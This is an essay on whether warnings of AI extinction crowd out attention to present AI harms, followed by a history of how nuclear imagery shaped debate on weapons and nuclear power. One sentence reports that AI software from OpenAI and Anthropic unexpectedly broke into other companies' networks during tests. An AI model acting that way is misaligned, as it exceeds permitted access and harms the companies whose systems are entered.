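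Apocalyptic articles can make up a growing share of AI coverage while coverage of other AI subjects also grows. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI one year, 10 of them apocalyptic, and 300 a few years later, 90 of them apocalyptic. The apocalyptic share has tripled, from 10% to 30%, but the number of other articles has risen from 90 to 210. A critic of apocalyptic talk could cite the tripled share and a defender could cite the 120 extra articles, but neither figure shows how many other articles the newspaper would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction.

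People who make the argument are often vague about whose attention they mean. Blake Richards and three colleagues were more specific in Noema in 2023, where they worried that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI. These audiences could respond differently, because a newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, while a regulator with a small staff has to choose what to work on.

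Critics disagree most about which subject apocalyptic talk crowds out. Some name present harms, others everyday applications, and a few name military dangers that they consider more realistic than a machine uprising.

### Wrongful arrests, deepfakes and wage theft

In June 2023, about a month after the statement on extinction risk, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price criticizes the editorial, especially its comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editorial also complains that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which benefits technology companies and makes a war with AI-powered weapons more likely, and that it lets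 a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. This last complaint is about who gets to speak rather than which subjects are discussed, since executives could also dominate a discussion of biased hiring software.

Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labor, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave a fuller account of the harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in early 2024. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that managers use to underpay workers. They argue that companies' unscientific reports about imaginary dangers "misdirect regulatory attention" away from these harms. Their example is the promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which Hanna and Bender call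 toothless.

The example shows that companies got away with weak promises while people were talking a great deal about extinction. It doesn't show that the White House would otherwise have obtained strong promises about wage theft, since companies often prefer voluntary commitments whatever the subject. Hanna and Bender also rely on a low opinion of the technology, comparing language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give random answers. That comparison has aged badly, since by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during tests. But the argument about attention doesn't depend on the comparison, because wrongful arrests would matter just as much if the models were brilliant.

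Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan questioned the urgency of the danger in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They pointed out that a pandemic was still under way, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They argued that if the statement's signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centers and handed everything to governments. This is a fair test of whether the signatories considered the danger immediate, but a weaker test of whether they considered it real, because someone can want to prepare for a danger ten years away.

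The complaint returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls to slow AI development and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not the executives believed it. Lennard found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

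That opposition to data centers is a problem for the argument, because it grew during three years when warnings of extinction were common. Lennard could reply that it would have grown faster without the warnings, or that the September warnings were meant to stop it. If so, campaigns against data centers should have lost support or news coverage that autumn.

Branko Marcetic suggests in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggeration does harm in another way, by encouraging people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready. He also suggests that it makes users who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. This could happen even if people had enough attention for every subject. A hospital manager who hears that AI is powerful enough to end civilization might conclude that it can read an X-ray. But advertising also exaggerates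 what AI can do, and hospital managers probably see more of it than warnings of extinction.

Some critics make a milder case. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, acknowledges long-term risks as well as current ones. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the group, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to extreme positions of both kinds, including the view that AI will save humanity. On this view, the problem is partly the quality of the argument, and a careful discussion of catastrophe would not be a distraction.

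People in the industry have made the same complaint. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Bender, by contrast, thinks companies use talk of doom to hide what they are doing. In a BBC article summarized in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she gave environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers as examples. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, reports that Bender and Hanna treat talk of doom as a form of hype in *The AI Con*, because such talk credits AI with extraordinary powers.

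### Everyday applications and innovation

In the summer of 2020, before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics online for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), from fields that included computing, literature and AI ethics. The researchers asked which stories about AI were dominant, how these differed from reality, who told them and which were missing. The academics described a choice between extremes, in which AI either threatens humanity or solves all its problems. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from critical and diverse voices.

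The missing stories were often modest ones about gardening, cooking, care for the elderly or tracking bird migration. One participant, who could not see well enough to drive, was looking forward to self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea. Another asked how people would think of AI if the first robot they saw in a film had been WALL-E, who tidies up an abandoned Earth, instead of a murderous computer.

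These interviews are evidence of what experts believed. Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories in circulation. They also asked participants which stories were missing, which invites people to name some. One participant offered an explanation unrelated to the apocalypse, which was that the present benefits of AI are mostly marginal and "make life a little bit easier around the corner". Small improvements are unlikely to make the front page in any year. If that is why stories about these benefits are rare, less talk of extinction would leave room for some other dramatic subject, and the benefits would still go unreported.

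*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation think tank, turns this concern into an argument about law. A technopanic is an intense reaction to a new technology by the public, politicians and academics. The paper accepts that AI raises serious problems, but argues that scare tactics "often crowd out reasoned deliberation" about it.

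Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that frightening stories attract readers, so news outlets compete to publish more of them. An editor at *The Guardian* said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. In their account, politicians then feel pressure to act, and they target whichever harm seems most prominent. The resulting rules might require licenses for powerful models or limit developers' computing power, and some beneficial products would never appear. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues warn against policy made in fear, citing the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the domestic surveillance that followed the September 11 attacks.

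The argument is weakest where it links frightening stories to laws. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that state legislatures and Congress had about 700 AI bills before them by April 2024, but that total includes bills of every kind. Two of their examples of government overreach concern ordinary harms. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month in 2023 over privacy, and two American senators wrote to Meta about spam, fraud and harassment. If politicians restrict AI because of privacy worries, an end to apocalyptic talk might not bring the light regulation that the paper recommends.

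The paper also draws on nuclear history, although it calls comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear weapons "inaccurate and unhelpful". In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life might end before the end of the century unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared and humanity survived, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues take as a reason to doubt sweeping controls on AI.

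Weiss-Blatt returned to the subject at the end of the year in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), where she describes an AI panic that peaked and then fell, partly because its promoters had gone too far. If apocalyptic talk provokes a backlash, it may limit its own share of attention, and other subjects would recover without help from critics.

James A. Lewis, whose CSIS essay traces fears of AI to old films, is more dismissive of regulation. He calls the many principles for responsible AI unnecessary at best, and expects that turning them into law would stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites. He thinks the neglected questions are how to share the wealth and leisure that automation creates, and how to help people move from old jobs to new ones. Hanna and Bender also want more discussion of work. But they see employers using AI to replace stable jobs with worse ones, whereas Lewis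 thinks fears of mass unemployment repeat a mistake people have made since the Luddites.

A more recent example is the driverless car. According to City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026), driverless cars make roads much safer, but New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, changed course on allowing them. The article blames fear, but also notes that a drivers' group supported by Uber welcomed the decision and that established businesses are often behind campaigns against new technology. Taxi drivers can oppose driverless cars to protect their jobs, without fearing an apocalypse, so Hochul's decision is poor evidence that apocalyptic talk crowded out other subjects.

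### Two complaints, opposite policies

Hanna and Bender want governments to regulate AI companies more strictly, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues want them to hold back. Yet the technopanic paper quotes Bender approvingly on the "distraction of sci-fi scenarios". The two sides have not yet had to agree on what people should talk about instead of extinction, so they can agree that people should talk about it less. The same space on a page could go to an article about wrongful arrests or to one about medical diagnosis.

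They also seem to disagree about what apocalyptic talk does. Hanna and Bender argue that it leads to weak regulation, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that it leads to excessive regulation. Both could be right if lawmakers responded to talk of extinction by imposing excessive rules on the few companies that train the largest models while failing to protect tenants from the software that landlords use to reject them. But that outcome wouldn't be evidence for more or less regulation in general.

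### The wrong nuclear danger

The third group of critics accepts catastrophe as a subject but objects to the narrow focus on one kind. In the AI Frontiers commentary of June 2026, the strategist P. W. Singer argues that researchers and policymakers have become fixated on machines launching nuclear weapons and neglect the ways AI could lead humans to launch them. He warns that AI could drive an arms race in which each side spends more and feels less secure, and that deepfakes and faulty analysis could mislead leaders into miscalculating. Leaders could also have less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Missiles that use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around defenses could cut that time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10.

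Singer gives several reasons to think the popular scenario is unlikely. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that involved nuclear decisions. Singer names agencies and foundations that have spent millions of dollars researching AI's readiness to start a nuclear war. He would like governments to concentrate on regulating the fast missiles instead.

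This version identifies both the neglected subject and the people who neglect it, so it should be easier to check than most. But Singer doesn't compare the millions for studies of machine launches with spending on arms races or missile defense, and the comparison might not support his argument. He also says Biden and Xi reached their agreement easily, so it took little diplomatic effort that could have gone to missiles.

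A case from 2026 is closer to what Singer fears. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. CNN published the story on September 18, while politicians and journalists were preoccupied with whether rogue AI would end humanity, and Biddle complains that few people seemed to notice.

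If Biddle is right about the response, the incident is a plausible example of crowding out, because it was a serious story tied to a specific date during a wave of apocalyptic coverage. But a story about a false intelligence report that did not start a war might have faded quickly in any month. Biddle also uses apocalyptic language himself to direct attention toward the Pentagon, describing the incident as something that "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species".

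### Price's low bar

Price's reply to the *Nature* editorial starts from a rule of safety management he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, an emergency room examines many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than examining several without one.

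Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, where a failure could kill everyone, Price suggests that the acceptable risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Because many AI researchers put the chance of disaster far above that, he concludes that people who want to set the concern aside need an exceptionally strong case.

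Price considers two objections. One is that nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI disaster. He answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who must choose have to use the estimates they have. The other, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anybody could stop any project by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are not tiny. But he doesn't address a gap in his comparison with aviation. The risk of flying is measured per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent. A chance of 1 in 10 million for each new model would be a different risk from the same chance for the whole century.

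The rule is a good reply to someone who says that extinction is too speculative to study. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that extinction dominates public debate, because a danger can deserve scrutiny without deserving magazine covers. The *Challenger* engineers needed a few managers to listen to them, and having the whole country picture an explosion would not have helped. Price argues that *Nature* had a special responsibility because no institution yet existed to assess the danger from AI. That is a reason for a leading journal to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't establish how much coverage the subject should get.

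Price also asks why people can't care about both immediate and long-term risks. Good regulation has to cover both, and decisions made now may limit what is possible later. He acknowledges that time and money are finite, and recommends that people working on the two kinds of risk work together.

### Checking each causal step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate about future systems. The researchers then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody from present harms.

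They accept that investment in AI grew sharply. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. But they attribute both the investment and the growing fear to ChatGPT, and add that more money could also support work on current problems. They point out that the tobacco and energy industries dominated discussion of their own products by playing down the risks. In their view, AI executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, and would be even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

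Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but concede that some distraction could occur. For example, somebody worried about extinction might see no use in removing biased and offensive material from training data, which might be a priority for somebody worried about current systems.

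This analysis is most valuable where it separates causes from coincidences. Showing that talk of doom and investment rose together doesn't establish that one caused the other, and ChatGPT is an obvious common cause. The same caution applies to the evidence on the other side. The deepfake laws show that California could legislate on present harms during a period of apocalyptic talk, but not how many such laws it would have passed otherwise.

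The rebuilt argument is also easier to refute than the original complaint. It claims all four effects together, so disproving one disproves the premise as written. A critic of apocalyptic talk needs to show only one way it leads to neglect, which might not be on the list, such as a newspaper assigning its only technology reporter to cover a statement about extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the lead authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organized a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. This may have influenced which examples seemed telling, but it is no reason to reject the reasoning, which anyone can check.

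### Worries that support each other

A stronger reply is that fear of extinction increases concern about present harms. A person who starts to worry about AI for one reason may begin to notice others. The two concerns may also share remedies. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that measures such as audits of AI systems would help with both. And an office created to examine dangerous models could also examine biased ones.

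Many people hold both worries. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe a study by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who interviewed early signatories of the pause letter. A few shared the letter's concern with extinction, but many were far more preoccupied with current problems. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat this as evidence that the signatories supported a cause they did not believe in. It could equally show that people with ordinary concerns saw an alarming letter as a chance to act on them. News coverage may not have distinguished between the letter's warnings and the signatories' own concerns. That would be a form of crowding out, because readers would have heard about extinction from people who had signed because they worried about disinformation.

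Narayanan, who questioned the urgency of extinction risk in 2023, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He separates a claim about individual opinions from a claim about the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks events have supported neither. He believes AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, beginning with President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) add experimental evidence against the claim about individual opinions.

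The two causes might not support each other equally. Some people who fear extinction complain that arguments about bias have taken over the word "safety" and made politicians hostile to it. This is the distraction argument in reverse. If the two causes compete for a fixed amount of attention, they can't both be losing to each other overall, though supporters of each could easily feel that theirs was.

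The two causes can also more plausibly support each other in public opinion than in budgets. A reader can become more concerned about both, but a foundation can't spend the same money on research on rogue AI and on tenants' rights. Audits and other remedies that serve both causes reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide what the auditors will look for.

### Evidence that would confirm or refute the premises

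Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could test whether attention to AI is limited by checking whether total coverage of AI rises after a burst of apocalyptic news. If a newspaper publishes 20 articles about a warning of extinction and its total AI coverage rises by 20, the warning displaced no other AI stories, whereas if the total stays the same, it displaced 20. A legislature is a better place to look for a fixed limit, because researchers can count the hearings.

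Counting can show whether apocalyptic talk takes a large share of attention, provided that everyone agrees on what to count. An article that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph could reasonably be counted or left out. Researchers have measured the share in news coverage. A share of a few percent would make the argument hard to sustain, at least for newspapers, but a large share would not settle it, because the apocalyptic articles might have displaced stories about something other than AI.

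Displacement is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Experimenters can make that comparison by showing apocalyptic headlines to some readers and different headlines to others. Outside an experiment, the best opportunity is a sudden warning unconnected to events in, say, housing or policing. The resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is an example. If articles about wrongful arrests became rarer in the following weeks while the arrests continued at the same rate, critics would have good evidence of displacement, especially if the drop was largest at the outlets that covered the resignation most heavily. If the articles did not become rarer, the evidence would favor the defenders.

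The test also has to match the complaint. Fewer articles about medical diagnosis would support Weiss-Blatt and colleagues but not Hanna and Bender, and an experiment on people's worries about bias can't show whether they have forgotten the benefits of AI. Testing Singer's complaint would require grant records and the agendas of diplomatic meetings, because the people he considers distracted are funders and officials.

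To show that apocalyptic talk has consequences, a critic would need to trace a particular decision. Committee records or interviews with staff might show that lawmakers dropped a bill on tenant screening because a bill on catastrophic risk had used up their time. A critic could also compare similar legislatures. The premise would gain support if those that spent the most time on extinction passed fewer laws on present harms than the others, and lose support if they passed as many or more.

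Counting articles cannot determine how much attention extinction deserves. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Biddle quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Someone who accepts that figure could agree with all the facts about how apocalyptic talk displaces other subjects and still think those subjects should give way, while a person who thinks the chance is near zero would object to even a few apocalyptic articles a year.

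## What nuclear imagery did to debate about nuclear technology

Images of nuclear destruction shaped debate about nuclear technology for nearly eight decades before people widely applied them to AI. If apocalyptic talk crowds out other subjects, we should find that in those decades frightened governments neglected civilian uses of nuclear technology, television audiences lost interest in ordinary problems, and the public rejected nuclear power because of the bomb. The evidence is strongest for the last effect, though the bomb's influence is hard to separate from that of accidents and cost.

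### The plan to give up the bomb

Some physicists feared a nuclear arms race before nuclear weapons existed. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, raised the problem with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. After Hiroshima, scientists formed groups to campaign for international control of atomic energy, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

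The American government asked Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, to prepare a policy. Oppenheimer led their technical advisers and wrote much of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which came out in March 1946. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos, the report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world. The Authority would oversee nuclear research and production, inspect for secret weapons work, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. It would also do its own advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognize a new threat. The United States would eventually give up its bombs and its secrets.

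Fear of the bomb made officials willing to discuss policies that would have seemed naive in 1940. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe find that even skeptics of international cooperation supported radical schemes for a time. Following their account, Hatz attributes this support to the bomb's spectacular impact and a sense of international crisis.

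Nuclear imagery also did not make the officials and scientists forget the benefits of nuclear energy. Many of the proposals for controlling atomic energy opened by describing it as both a promise and a threat, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, their supporters ruled out a simple ban because it would have sacrificed the promise. This is evidence about a small group soon after Hiroshima, and weaker evidence about newspaper readers. Because the bomb had just destroyed two cities, nobody can tell how much the photographs added to the effect of the destruction itself.

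On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN commission in the most apocalyptic speech of the period. Williams (2005) quotes the opening, in which Baruch told the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" ("quick" is an old word for living). Baruch had changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in two ways that made it harder to accept. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, which put disarmament before controls, so each government wanted the other to take the first risk.

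Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control, so it was evidently talking about the end of the world while expecting its own remedy to fail. Oppenheimer later described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

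The United States and the Soviet Union were stuck on vetoes, inspections and who would disarm first, and they would have disagreed about these whatever language they used. A critic of apocalyptic language could still argue that Baruch's choice between "World Peace or World Destruction" left no room for a smaller agreement. Frightening language helped put international control on the agenda, but it didn't give either government a reason to trust the other.

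Lilienthal himself came to dislike the language. In 1947, as first chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, he complained that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would not get the country anywhere. Overpeck (2012) points out in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* that conservatives made the same complaint about a television film some 35 years later.

### A hundred million viewers

The American network ABC broadcast the film *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. About 100 million people watched missiles destroy Kansas City and radiation sicken the survivors around it. Activists for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, organized viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. One of them boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Supporters of nuclear deterrence also expected the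 film to sway the public, and they dreaded it. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

Because the broadcast date of *The Day After* was known in advance, researchers could question people before and after it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. Nuclear war had become more salient to them. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, wanted less to survive it, and felt less able to prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

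Many of these changes appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the weeks of publicity, which meant that non-viewers were no longer an unaffected comparison group. People also chose whether to watch, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed from the start.

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found a similar pattern. The social psychologist Susan Fiske summarized their results and those of about a dozen other studies of the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a chapter for the Institute of Medicine. She reports that Feldman and Sigelman's respondents became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chance of rebuilding the country. Some also worried more, particularly those with less education. People thought about nuclear war more if they had read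 about the film in a newspaper or talked about it with others.

The studies in Fiske's review found that the broadcast of *The Day After* had essentially no effect on attitudes toward arms control or defense spending. The studies used national, local and classroom samples, and researchers questioned people anywhere from minutes to months after the broadcast. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) reached the same conclusion in *Before and after the day after*, using random nationwide telephone surveys conducted before and after the film that evening. The one surprise was that support rallied to President Reagan, whose nuclear buildup the activists had hoped to discredit. The salience of nuclear war faded within several weeks.

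One exception is a study that included 316 students who had not seen the film. It found that viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became somewhat more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Fiske also cites early papers by Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence that people's sense of political influence and their estimate of the chance of war stayed the same, but Schofield and Pavelchak's 1989 article reports that both changed. The finding on policy is much firmer than the finding on how powerless people felt.

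One possible reason support for a freeze didn't rise is that 77% of Americans already favored one, which left fewer people for the film to persuade. But this doesn't explain why opinions on defense spending didn't change either, since Americans were far more divided about that. Fiske argues that political preferences come mostly from lifelong values and group loyalties, which a single evening of television rarely alters. Two families whom the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed fit this account. The family that supported deterrence called the film propaganda, and the family that supported a freeze called it a slap in the face to complacent people.

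Polls from the same months offer a rough test of displacement. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis (Powell, 2023), collects poll questions from the Roper Center's archive, including some that asked Americans to name the country's main problem. One poll, from December 8, 1983, came less than three weeks after the broadcast of the most-watched television film in American history, and Carl Sagan had also campaigned that autumn to publicize nuclear winter. In that poll, 18% gave an answer related to nuclear war, twice the average for the year. This was a distant second to the economy or jobs, which 52% named.

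The film also did not make Americans much more worried than they already were. In June 1983, 51% said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. The figure rose to 59% in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60% in December, after the film aired. The share who considered nuclear war likely or inevitable fell from about 40% in 1982 to 22.5% in 1991. Powell averaged questions with different wordings and time spans, so these figures are approximate, but the decline fits the improvement in relations between the superpowers better than it fits the timing of the broadcast.

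This is encouraging for defenders of apocalyptic metaphors, but unemployment was above 8% in late 1983, and people knew about it without reading the news. A less familiar problem might have lost public attention without pollsters noticing. The present harms of AI include both kinds. A worker who has lost a job to software knows about it, but a tenant rejected by software may not know that software was involved.

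The film may have crowded out discussion of what to do with nuclear weapons. Overpeck finds that in the weeks around the broadcast, journalists paid more attention to whether it would traumatize viewers than to its politics or its science. Many stories the next day opened with distraught viewers, even when reporters had found just as many calm ones. Hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. Powell cites a 1989 study by Rubin and Cummings, who were disappointed to find that television news accepted the prospect of annihilation without examining the policies that might lead to it or prevent it.

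The film's most influential viewer was Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell credits it with starting a change in Reagan's thinking that led to his 1987 agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. Powell also repeats a story that Reagan said so in a telegram to the director, Nicholas Meyer, but Meyer has since called the telegram a myth. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and sped up research on a missile shield, which he considered the best hope of preventing a war. The film could have strengthened his wish to avoid nuclear war without changing his view of how to do it.

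### From the bomb to the power station

The head of ABC's film division thought of making *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, after seeing *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. If a film about a reactor could lead an executive to think of war, images of the bomb could presumably affect how the public thought about reactors. The public response to nuclear power is the closest historical parallel to the complaint that images of catastrophe hide the benefits of AI. Nuclear power stations emit almost no air pollution and kill far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal does, yet many countries have restricted or abandoned them.

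In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traced the imagery to the discovery of radioactivity around 1900. Popular writers were soon promising that atomic energy would make deserts bloom and warning that it might blow up the planet. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. Weart argued that people attached much older stories about forbidden knowledge and the remaking of the world to a technology that hardly anyone understood. After Hiroshima, the frightening half of this imagery had a real event behind it. Weart thought that people shifted much of their anxiety to reactors when atmospheric tests ended in 1963 and interest in the bomb declined.

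The American government had tried to replace the image well before then. In 1953 President Eisenhower's advisers drafted a frank speech about what nuclear war would do to the United States, but he rejected the drafts as too bleak. The speech he gave that December, "Atoms for Peace", offered to share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. Traveling exhibitions, a postage stamp and a Walt Disney film called *Our Friend the Atom* (1957) spread this more cheerful image around the world. But new events kept renewing the old one. In March 1954, three months after the speech, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat.

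Atoms for Peace also undermined its own message, because reactors can make plutonium for bombs. Summerscales notes that some countries, including India and Pakistan, developed weapons after receiving help with peaceful programs. Connecting power stations with bombs was therefore reasonable as well as emotional. It is fairer to say that imagery misled the public into believing a power station could explode like a nuclear bomb, which is impossible because the fuel is too dilute.

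The best evidence that people had mixed up nuclear power with nuclear weapons comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and handguns, although they expected it to kill very few people in a normal year. They feared an exceptional year, and many described a reactor accident that killed hundreds of thousands of people, which resembles a nuclear attack more than anything that has happened at a power station.

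In a later word-association survey, Slovic, James Flynn and Mark Layman telephoned more than 3,300 people and asked what came to mind when they heard the words "underground nuclear waste repository". The most common of the roughly 10,000 answers were words such as "dangerous", "death" and "pollution". Hardly anyone mentioned benefits such as jobs or electricity. Dread seems to have crowded the benefits out of people's minds, though a waste dump is the least attractive part of the industry and might bring few benefits to mind anyway. The researchers made their calls after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so the answers can't show whether the dread came from mushroom clouds or from reactors.

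The theory that the bomb turned people against nuclear power does not fit the timing well. American schoolchildren practiced hiding from nuclear attack in the 1950s, when atomic electricity was popular. Utilities ordered reactors in growing numbers until 1973, and in the mid-1970s most Americans still wanted more of them. Weart's idea that anxiety moved from bombs to reactors can explain the delay, but it could explain almost any delay. The environmental movement and the construction of reactors near people's homes are simpler explanations.

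Accidents plainly affected support for nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. Soon afterward, a survey of 814 American adults for the Civil Society Institute, an advocacy group, found that 46% would support more reactors in the United States. The group compared this with a Gallup poll of March 2010 in which 62% supported nuclear power. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because a person can support existing power stations without wanting new ones. Germany's reaction is clearer evidence, since its government decided within months to close all its reactors by 2022.

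Cost may have mattered more than fear. Orders for American reactors collapsed within two years of the 1973 peak, well before Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Frightened voters can raise costs by demanding stricter rules and delaying construction, so the two causes aren't fully separate. But a utility that can't afford the loan for a reactor would probably cancel it even if nobody associated reactors with bombs.

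Comparisons between countries also suggest that imagery alone did not determine whether a country adopted nuclear power. The French saw the same photographs as everyone else, yet France came to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. Its government promoted nuclear power with the help of Atoms for Peace exhibitions, one of which visited Hiroshima. Apocalyptic associations probably made nuclear power easier to oppose, and harder to defend after an accident, but they did not prevent governments with strong reasons, such as a lack of oil, from building reactors.

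### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" to describe how survivors of Hiroshima stopped feeling in order to keep functioning. Slovic uses it for the more ordinary tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A single death seems tragic to anyone who hears about it, but few people feel any difference between 87 deaths and 88.

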